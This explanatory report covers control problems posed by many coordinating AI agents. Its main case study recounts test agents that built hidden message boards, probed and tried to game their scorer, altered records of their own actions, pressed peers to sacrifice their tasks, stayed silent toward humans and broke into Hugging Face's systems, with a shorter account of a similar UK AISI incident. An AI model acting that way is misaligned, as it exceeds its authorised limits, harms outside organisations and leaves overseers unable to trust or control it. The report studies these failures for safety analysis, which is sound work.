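# Why many coordinating AI systems pose a different control problem from a single misaligned model

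## What changes when one model becomes many agents

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents in which one agent's actions can change what the others do or know. Most work on AI safety has been about whether a single system is misaligned, and how its developers would notice and stop it. A system is misaligned when it pursues something that its developer or user did not intend and would not accept. Companies now also run agents in groups, sometimes hundreds at a time, and some researchers argue that such a group poses a separate control problem that making each agent safe does not solve. Control here means any technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects, limits or stops harmful behaviour by AI systems.

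### From one assistant to two hundred

Suppose a software company starts with one coding assistant built on a large language model. The model receives and produces text, but cannot change a file or run a program by itself. It becomes part of an agent when the company surrounds it with software, called a harness, that gives it tools such as a file editor, a terminal or a web search and lets it use them repeatedly. The harness turns the model's text into actions and turns the results back into text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on its task, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. An assistant that reads a bug report, edits the code, runs the tests and tries again when they fail is therefore an agent,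 while a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

Some months later the company runs two hundred assistants by starting the same model two hundred times. Each running copy is an instance. The instances share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds, but each has its own context, meaning the instructions, files and messages it currently receives as input. Copying is cheap, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of instances.

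All two hundred assistants read from and write to one repository, the shared store of the company's code. That already makes them a multi-agent system. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, whether the agents exchange messages or just edit the same files. If one assistant renames a function, the other 199 then work with the new name, even though the assistants exchanged no messages.

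The company can let equal assistants each pick their own work, or it can set up an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks to subagents. A large group of agents working towards a shared aim, with or without a leader, is called a swarm. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried both arrangements. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the equal agents claimed tasks through a shared file, and that twenty of them slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Cursor then split the roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers did the tasks, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Organised this way, which Fortune (2026) likened to a software team, the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in close to a week. Such groups remain unusual outside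 programming. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that deliberate coordination between agents was rare.

### Controlling a single agent

While the company had one assistant, it could control that assistant in four ways. It could test the assistant before use, on ordinary tasks and on tasks that might provoke misbehaviour. It could inspect the assistant's output by having a programmer read each change before it entered the repository. It could restrict the assistant's tools, for instance by denying access to customer data. And it could switch the assistant off, which is simplest if the assistant is corrigible, meaning it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible.

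In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) trace most current safeguards to this setting, in which one model responds to one user under stable oversight. Reid and colleagues warn that even for single agents, researchers often disagree about how to address failures or how to measure their frequency.

With a single model, there is one decision-maker, one record to read and one system to stop. Testing the assistant therefore tests the same system that will later choose the actions. With two hundred assistants, a planner may start a code change, a worker may interpret the task differently, and another agent may merge the result into yet another agent's work.

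When there is only one record, a programmer investigating a failure can read the log from top to bottom, which Reid and colleagues call a straightforward matter of record-keeping. In a group, the reasoning is scattered across many contexts, "with no single record holding the whole picture", and the amount to read grows with the number of agents. Stopping an agent is also different in a group. If the company halts one assistant out of two hundred, the others keep working from whatever it has already written to the repository, and any subagents it started may keep running too.

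Several kinds of harm can follow, and the four measures catch some better than others. A bad output is a single harmful product, such as a function with a security hole, which a careful reader can find by examining the function. A harmful course of action is a series of steps that cause harm in combination. An assistant might delete a test that keeps failing, then change the code the test protected, then publish the release, and a reviewer who saw only one of those steps might approve it. An omission is a harmful failure to act, such as not reporting, not objecting or not sharing evidence. If an assistant notices a flaw in the payment system and carries on without mentioning it, there is no faulty output to inspect.

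In a group, different agents may carry out different steps of a harmful course of action, and two hundred assistants may each leave the same flaw unaddressed. Lin describes a mild case of such omission at Cursor, where agents of equal status made small, safe changes and none took on the hard problems.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In a report published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objectives. They leave out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single system. For example, two hundred assistants that each occasionally write an insecure function would not qualify, however many insecure functions they wrote in total.

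Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to fit their behaviour together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. To let an emergency vehicle pass, cars move right under the American rules and left under the Indian rules. Both copies aimed to clear the road, but they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

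Much newer models have shown the same weakness in programming. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two agents each add one feature to the same code and let them message each other. Agents running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, leading models of late 2025, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke commitments and were wrong about what their partners were doing.

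Conflict arises between agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly as any outcome in which at least one agent could have done better without leaving the others worse off. An exhausted fishery counts, as does a war. They cite Piatti and colleagues, who put 15 language models in charge of shared resources such as a fishing lake and a common pasture. Even the most advanced of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Two agents that serve their users faithfully will still conflict if those users want incompatible things.

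Collusion, in the broad sense that matters for control, is coordination that benefits the agents or their task at the expense of the people they should serve. For example, an assistant that writes code and an assistant that reviews it would collude if each approved the other's work without properly checking it. The standard case involves pricing algorithms, which are older and simpler than language models. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their prices to collude. This remains an inference from prices, since nobody observed an agreement, and the algorithms may have been able to collude without one.

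Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, but greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse. Cursor's experience fits the first prediction. Hundreds of its worker agents eventually changed the same code with few clashes, though this was due partly to the models and partly to the division of agents into planners and workers.

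Hammond and colleagues also name seven risk factors, conditions that can bring on a failure largely regardless of what the agents aim at:

- information asymmetries, where some agents know things that others do not;
- network effects, where a small change in the agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures, where training or competition favours undesirable behaviour;
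- destabilising dynamics, where agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops;
- problems of commitment and trust, where agents cannot make believable promises;
- emergent agency, where harmless parts combine into something with new goals or capabilities;
- multi-agent security, meaning the new openings that a group offers to attackers.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, which announced this list in February 2025, described most of these dynamics as not yet present.

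### The argument in five premises

The argument that groups of agents pose a separate control problem appears in many papers and forms. It can be stated as five premises and a conclusion.

1. A group can have harmful properties that no member has. A property is compositional if a group is sure to have it whenever each member has it, and this premise denies that safety is such a property. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) presents two agents that are each safe on every input and unsafe as a pair. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises the further possibility that several simple systems inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals and capabilities differ from those of every member.

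2. Coordination lets a group do what separate agents cannot. Agents coordinate when they adjust what they do to one another, by messages, by observation or by following a common plan. The software company wants some of this, or it would have no use for an orchestrator. Coordination is unsanctioned when it happens among agents whose operators meant them to work separately, as in the multi-day attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, feared the joint work of many capable agents more than the sudden rise of a single one, because their division of labour and speed could outstrip human oversight.

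3. Agents that run on the same model fail together and copy one another. A correlated failure is one in which many agents fail in the same way at the same time because they share a model, a context or an environment. Reid and colleagues see no parallel to this in a workforce of people who think independently. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so that sixteen agents were no help. The shared task may explain this without any appeal to the shared model. Copying adds to the problem, because models that developers have trained to be agreeable tend to defer to whatever the other agents appear to believe.

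4. A group can stay silent, and its silence defeats checks that rely on its members. A company with two hundred assistants cannot have a person read everything, so it asks some agents to review the others and expects subagents to report trouble. Those checks work only if the agents speak up. Bisconti and colleagues warn that supervising models can inherit the biases of the agents they watch or get caught in the same feedback loops. Silence of this kind needs no agreement among the agents, since a shared blind spot is enough.

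5. Safeguards that address one agent at a time miss all this. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) holds that safety tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads through the others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes a milder position, that measures for single agents cannot fully capture failures of interaction. The milder version leaves room for such measures to catch a good deal.

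Risk can grow faster than the number of agents, so control must address the group. Bisconti and colleagues state directly that risk can grow this way, although their paper is conceptual and leaves experiments for later. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for governing agents in companies, similarly treats a group's risk as its members' separate risks plus a further amount for their interactions.

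The argument does not assume an attacker or a misaligned member. The two claims in its conclusion depend on different premises. If groups have harmful properties that tests of single agents miss, the company has reason to test and watch the group, even if two hundred assistants are exactly two hundred times as risky as one. The claim about growth holds only if coordination, correlated failure or silence adds harm faster than the company adds agents.

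## Agents that coordinated without permission in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 AI agents separately when they found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes this as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. It is also the most detailed evidence so far for the premise that coordination lets a group do what separate agents cannot.

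Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside investigation the same day. They inferred the agents' aims mostly from chains of thought, the text a model writes to itself while it works. Statements about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are therefore interpretations of that text, and something else may have driven the agent's behaviour.

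### Early message boards

OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal service shared by many agents, asking any of them to upload the file. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board.

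On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test that were using an improvised message board, and advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' traffic disabled the shared service. OpenAI then took the service offline, fixed the fault it had found and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July.

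According to OpenAI, the leaders handling incidents did not realise at the time that a message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed signals. Staff fixed a security fault and an outage, but the agents still tended to look for one another, and by 8 July agents had found a new place to leave messages.

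### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which serves as proof that it broke in. An automated scorer marks the attempt.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and meant each to work alone. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work because it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

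Many of the tasks had no solution because the specified flaw gave no route to the flag, an unintentional error in the benchmark. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 tasks, or 22% of the set, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to reason. An agent with a solvable task and a small reasoning budget would mostly have finished before it had any reason to use the board.

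### The message board and its organisers

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. Most did not think submitting the flag would be enough, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also read each agent's transcript, the record of its actions, and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had installed no such check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have scored full marks just by submitting the flag.

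Nearly everything that followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was therefore an attempt to get around an obstacle that did not exist. Hundreds of agents relied on the same misreading of a paper. This fits the premise about correlated failure, although the paper could also have misled agents running on different models.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder and a far larger budget arrived. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where the bracketed word replaces something OpenAI withheld. The founder sent it a file of notes so it could take over the research. PHASEONE[big] reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," and began assigning work on several ways to make the scorer accept an illegitimate answer.

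PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. The agents that took its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It was an important organiser, but other agents issued most of the assignments. Nobody had appointed an organiser, whereas at Cursor engineers had decided which agents would plan and which would work.

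The agents also developed rules for working together. They marked shared resources with an owner, asked others to hold off, and announced risky steps so that anyone could veto them. When a teammate's file disappeared and the teammate didn't answer, one agent checked how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and put up its own copy after nobody objected. The teammate thanked it on returning. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a much riskier step, and went ahead when nobody did.

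Agents invented some conventions more than once. On 9 July, one agent set up a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later, a different agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, invented mailboxes again because the board had become too crowded to read, and this time the idea spread. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

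### Agents that risked their own task

The scorer ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so a lone agent could never have used what its submission revealed about the scorer. In a group, one agent could submit an answer and the others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues regard this kind of experiment as impossible for lone agents, which makes it the clearest support in the incident for the premise about coordination.

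Other experiments could destroy an agent's chance of completing its task, or end its run. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One volunteer promised to report back after a dangerous test, and its transcript ends immediately afterwards. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed alarm and told everyone not to repeat the test.

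Agents recruiting others could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment that would almost certainly mean losing its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word, arguing that KAM1196A had nothing to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided that the sacrifice was rational. It probably went through with the experiment, though the investigators did not confirm this.

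*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026), by two outside researchers who examined both accounts of the incident, lists self-sacrifice as a striking feature of the group, alongside a group identity, a dialect and a hierarchy based on merit. The agents' own calculations make the sacrifices look smaller. Many volunteers had already seen the flag, and they called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to fail them for it. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to stop early because it considered its "own utility" to be "maybe already near zero". The agent that had first proposed experiments on the scorer cancelled its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

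Still, agents shared a great deal for nothing in return. They posted discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, where an agent uses the others' work but contributes only to its own task. Agents rarely made explicit trades, where one helps another in exchange for the same favour.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, agents began to get past the controls meant to confine them. The next morning, the agent that had founded the board noticed that Hugging Face held a restricted dataset of other agents' attempts at similar tasks, and asked whether anyone could get access. An agent took up the request and reported a first result on 10 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

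On 11 July, once one agent confirmed that the attack was working, the share of agents on the board taking part rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. The investigators counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of these soon joined. Roughly 700 agents took part overall, and about 60% of the messages and files on the board that afternoon concerned the attack.

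The 90% figure covers only agents that had already found the board and spent time there, and some of them may have taken part only briefly. It therefore doesn't estimate how a typical agent in the test would have behaved. It does show that agents who were already cooperating put up little resistance to a much more serious project.

During the attack, agents called JAN183411 and LILY took over as organisers and divided the others among separate lines of work. PHASEONE[big] contributed some assignments but was not a main coordinator, and it seems to have disengaged once it found no link between Hugging Face and its own task. Stopping PHASEONE[big] on 10 July would probably not have prevented the attack, since other agents started and ran it.

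Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
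| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an effort to understand the scorer, while OpenAI describes it as agents looking for solutions to steal. The two motives often overlapped, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both an answer and a clue to how the scorer had judged it. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Their interpretation better explains why agents that already had a correct flag carried on, but the counts alone cannot show which account is right.

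Agents often recognised that the attack lay outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. One agent did call the activity malicious and refuse to join. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and obeyed when a third agent vetoed this as social engineering. No agent is known to have warned a human.

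### How it ended

Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, before OpenAI had noticed the attack. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a separate alert.

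That alert concerned activity against OpenAI's own systems that had continued after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Some of it came from agents that ran on a different internal model and had picked up material left by earlier agents. A later set of agents also rediscovered the message board and took over the signing scheme. The earlier agents' messages remained after their runs ended, so later agents could find them and continue from them.

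### How much the investigation can establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover, with small gaps, a little over 90% of what agents did on the board between 7 and 13 July. They could not run the research model themselves because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted the narrow range of dates, which it gives as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts did come from that week. Leech and Fraser put much more weight on what happened outside those dates. They argue that over two months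 OpenAI failed to monitor, detect and respond to activity on its own systems, most of which was in something close to English. OpenAI's technical report covers some of those two months, but it is the company's account of its own conduct.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI in other ways. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and limited verbatim quotations from chains of thought to thirty. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. Cotra has not played the incident down since. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that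 it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

A more serious weakness is that the investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but doubt they would have noticed if it had.

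Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were, and their coordination is the reason the case matters here. Counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than accounts of what an agent intended. In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents also altered the records of their own actions, though every alteration the investigators found was a small test apparently aimed at the automated scorer.

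OpenAI ran the agents without the instructions and safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary tests, it found that adding its products' instructions and harness could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the incident is a poor guide to how often customers' agents would do anything similar. However, OpenAI produced the result after the incident, and a model's tendency in tests may not carry over to a group in which hundreds of other agents are already taking part.

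It remains partly unclear whether coordination helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably would not have reached alone. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. Nobody has rerun the test with the same agents and no message board. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of the intrusion to one instance of its research model, which suggests that a single capable agent may have done much of the decisive work. Wijk and colleagues credit the important breakthroughs to at least two agents and describe others reproducing and extending those breakthroughs. The case supports the premise about coordination, most clearly for experiments that only a group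 could run, but it does not show how much of the harm depended on coordination.

### A similar incident at the UK AI Security Institute

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI made its incident public, agents in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began acting against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI, which tests advanced models before and after release, had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. The programmer Simon Willison, quoting the accompanying technical paper on his blog, reports that AISI made 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet (Willison, 2026). The agents' efforts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

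An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 carried out most of the behaviour, and one running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a couple of the actions, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI had not expected anything so severe and saw signs of possible deception. Wijk and colleagues cite the case as an example of another company's agents using improvised message boards.

The AISI case involved a different developer's model and a different tester, which makes it harder to attribute the July incident to some peculiarity of OpenAI's training. The AISI case was also much smaller, and the 19 instances are a count of unsanctioned actions, so they do not show how often agents coordinated. Both cases came from cybersecurity tests in which the testers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so they do not show how often agents would seek one another out during ordinary work.

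## When risk grows faster than the number of agents

About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the incident cannot show whether 700 agents are more or less than 700 times as risky as one. That depends on how many agents a given harm requires, whether agents fail together, and whether one agent's misbehaviour leads others to misbehave. Simple probability models show how much each factor matters, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much groups of agents gain and lose by coordinating.

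### Risk as probability times harm

Risk here means the probability of a harmful event multiplied by the size of the harm. If there is a 1% chance that an agent deletes a database worth $1 million, the risk is $10,000.

Suppose each of the software company's coding assistants misbehaves during a project with probability p, independently of the others, and causes separate damage of size H when it does. The expected damage from n assistants is then n × p × H, so two hundred assistants are two hundred times as risky as one. Risk grows faster than the number of agents if the risk per agent rises as the group gets larger.

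Four illustrative models with invented numbers show what happens when these assumptions change. Three of them assume that each agent has a 1% chance of misbehaving, a figure nobody has measured, and the table gives the probability of harm in each.

| Assumption | 1 agent | 10 agents | 100 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One misbehaving agent is enough | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| Harm takes three misbehaving agents | 0% | 0.011% | 7.9% | 76% |
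| All agents misbehave together or not at all | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

### Harms that take one agent

Some harms need only one agent and can happen only once. If one assistant publishes the company's customer data, a second assistant that publishes the same data does no further harm. If each of n assistants independently has a probability p of misbehaving in this way, the chance that none does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, ten assistants create a 9.6% chance of a leak. This is slightly less than ten times the risk from one assistant, because sometimes more than one misbehaves in the same project. With 100 assistants the chance is 63%, well below a hundred times the risk from one.

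A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) sets the same limit. If agents make errors independently and a single surviving error spoils the result, the chance that a group of n agents fails is at most n times the chance that one agent fails. In some systems, one agent can be enough to spoil the result. Wolf and colleagues found that a single deceptive agent could cancel everything a group of models had gained by working together, as summarised in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026).

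A rise from 1% to 63% would alarm any company, but the company could predict it by testing one assistant and doing the arithmetic. This kind of harm does not support the claim that risk grows faster than the number of agents.

### Harms that take several agents

Other harms need several agents. Suppose the company lets no assistant release software alone, so that one must write the code, another must approve it and a third must publish it. A harmful release then takes three willing assistants. The chance of having at least three among n is

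1 − (1 − p)^n − n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1) − ½·n·(n − 1)·p²·(1 − p)^(n−2),

where the subtracted terms are the chances of having none, exactly one and exactly two. With ten assistants the result is about 0.011%, and with 100 it is 7.9%. Ten times the agents bring some 700 times the risk, because ten assistants form only 120 different groups of three, while 100 assistants form 161,700.

The growth eventually slows, since no probability can exceed 100%. With these numbers, the risk per agent peaks at around 340 agents. Beyond that point, three willing agents are probably already present, so adding more changes little. Such rapid growth therefore occurs while the harm is still unlikely.

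The model also depends on the willing agents finding one another and on nobody stopping them. Three willing assistants that never meet cannot act together, which is why a message board like the one OpenAI's agents built matters so much. The second condition is just as important. Suppose each unwilling assistant has a 5% chance of raising an alarm that stops the release. With ten assistants, the risk drops only slightly, to 0.008%. With 100, it drops from 7.9% to about 0.056%, because there are almost a hundred potential whistleblowers. Ten times as many agents then bring only seven times the risk, so the risk grows more slowly than the number of agents. The argument about several willing agents therefore also depends on the unwilling ones staying silent, and in July no agent is known to have warned a human.

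There is some evidence that agents can do more harm together than apart. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* lists dangerous capabilities among the properties a group can have even if none of its members has them. *From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of security research, reports that agents' fraud succeeded more often when they collaborated more deeply, and concludes that collusion does more than combine the agents' separate abilities. But how closely agents collaborate can vary without any change in their number, so this result doesn't show how risk grows as agents are added.

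### Agents that fail together

Now suppose the assistants all misbehave at once or not at all, perhaps because they share a model and have all received the same misleading instruction. The chance of failure stays at 1% however many assistants the company runs, but each failure involves all of them.

If 100 assistants each have a 1% chance of misbehaving on a project and fail independently, about one misbehaves per project. If they all fail together, none misbehave in about 99 projects out of 100, and all 100 misbehave in the remaining one. The average damage is the same in both cases if each assistant causes separate damage, but a company that can clean up after one bad assistant every time may be unable to clean up after 100 at once.

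Risk grows faster than the number of agents here only if damage grows faster than the number that fail at once. That is plausible where the agents back each other up. For example, if damage rose with the square of the number of failing agents, 100 assistants that fail together would be about fifty times as risky as 100 that fail independently.

Joint failure also makes a small group more likely to reach a threshold. If harm takes three agents and the company runs ten, the risk is 0.011% when agents fail independently and 1% when they fail together. With 100 agents, joint failure lowers the risk from 7.9% to 1%.

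*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tests how often AI agents overload a shared resource. When four agents shared capacity for two, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 overloaded it in 72.5% of cases and groups of smaller models in 53.8%. Four agents that each tossed a coin would overload it in 31.25% of cases. The paper suggests that greater reasoning ability may make agents act more alike. But agents that chose independently would overload the resource about as often as the larger models did if each used it three times out of four. The experiment's 43 runs also varied several things at once and used old models, so the results are weak evidence that agents' failures are linked.

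### Misbehaviour that spreads

In the last model, one agent's misbehaviour causes others to misbehave, by example, by persuasion or through something it leaves behind. Let R be the average number of further agents that each misbehaving agent affects. One agent leads to R others, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the chain dies out, and its average length, counting the first agent, is

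1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.6 the average chain involves 2.5 agents, and at R = 0.9 it involves ten. When R is above 1, the sum has no limit. The chain may end early by chance, or it may become an outbreak that ends only when there are no new agents left to affect. In a large group where any agent can affect any other at random, the share z that an outbreak reaches solves z = 1 − e^(−Rz). At R = 1.2 this share is about 31%, and the same equation gives a 31% chance that one misbehaving agent starts an outbreak. Epidemiologists use these equations for infectious diseases.

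Doubling R from 0.6 to 1.2 can therefore turn a chain of two or three agents into an outbreak among hundreds. But if R stays at 0.6 whatever the size of the group, risk grows only in proportion to the number of agents, because twice as many agents start twice as many short chains.

Growth becomes faster when R rises with the size of the group, as it might if every agent reads the same message board and each newcomer is one more agent to influence. Suppose that 1% of agents misbehave unprompted and that each misbehaving agent has a 0.06% chance of affecting any particular other agent. In a group of 1,000, R is 0.6 and about 25 agents end up misbehaving. Doubling the group to 2,000 raises R to 1.2 and the number of misbehaving agents to nearly 700. If each agent deals with only a handful of neighbours, adding agents elsewhere leaves R unchanged and doesn't cause this disproportionate increase.

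No one has measured R for agents in ordinary use. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that larger models came to agree almost completely and corrected almost no errors, while small ones stayed more independent. That would mean R is higher for more capable models.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

When harm takes several agents, the growth in risk depends on whether agents can achieve more together than apart. Anthropic tested this on a useful task in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), asking 45 agents to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could write to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent then decided whether each vulnerability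 was real and new.

For comparison, the researchers ran agents that worked separately, each on an assigned part of the code. Both groups used Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The coordinating agents therefore found about ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, while the separate agents found about three.

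Much of this advantage came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to each project's core code, and about half of the 266 vulnerabilities were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per finding. The rounded figures still put the coordinating agents somewhat ahead, at about five findings per million tokens, but one run of each kind is not enough to establish a difference of that size.

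The coordinating agents also found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so there was no sign that they became more productive the longer they worked together. The 45 coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the separate agents found, so a company that wanted to find as many as possible would run both setups. Coordinating agents running a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 vulnerabilities.

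Coordination led the agents to build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability. Anthropic expects this sort of specialisation to beat separate searching in future. The experiment doesn't show that, because the coordinating agents had two advantages, a forum and the freedom to choose where to search. Testing separate agents with the same freedom would have shown how much the forum contributed. Anthropic also kept the number of agents at 45, so the experiment doesn't show whether 90 agents would have found twice as many vulnerabilities.

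Groups of agents are unusually well suited to searching for vulnerabilities, because if one agent misses a flaw, it does not spoil the others' work. An attacker could split the search among agents just as easily.

### Game-building and a flooded queue

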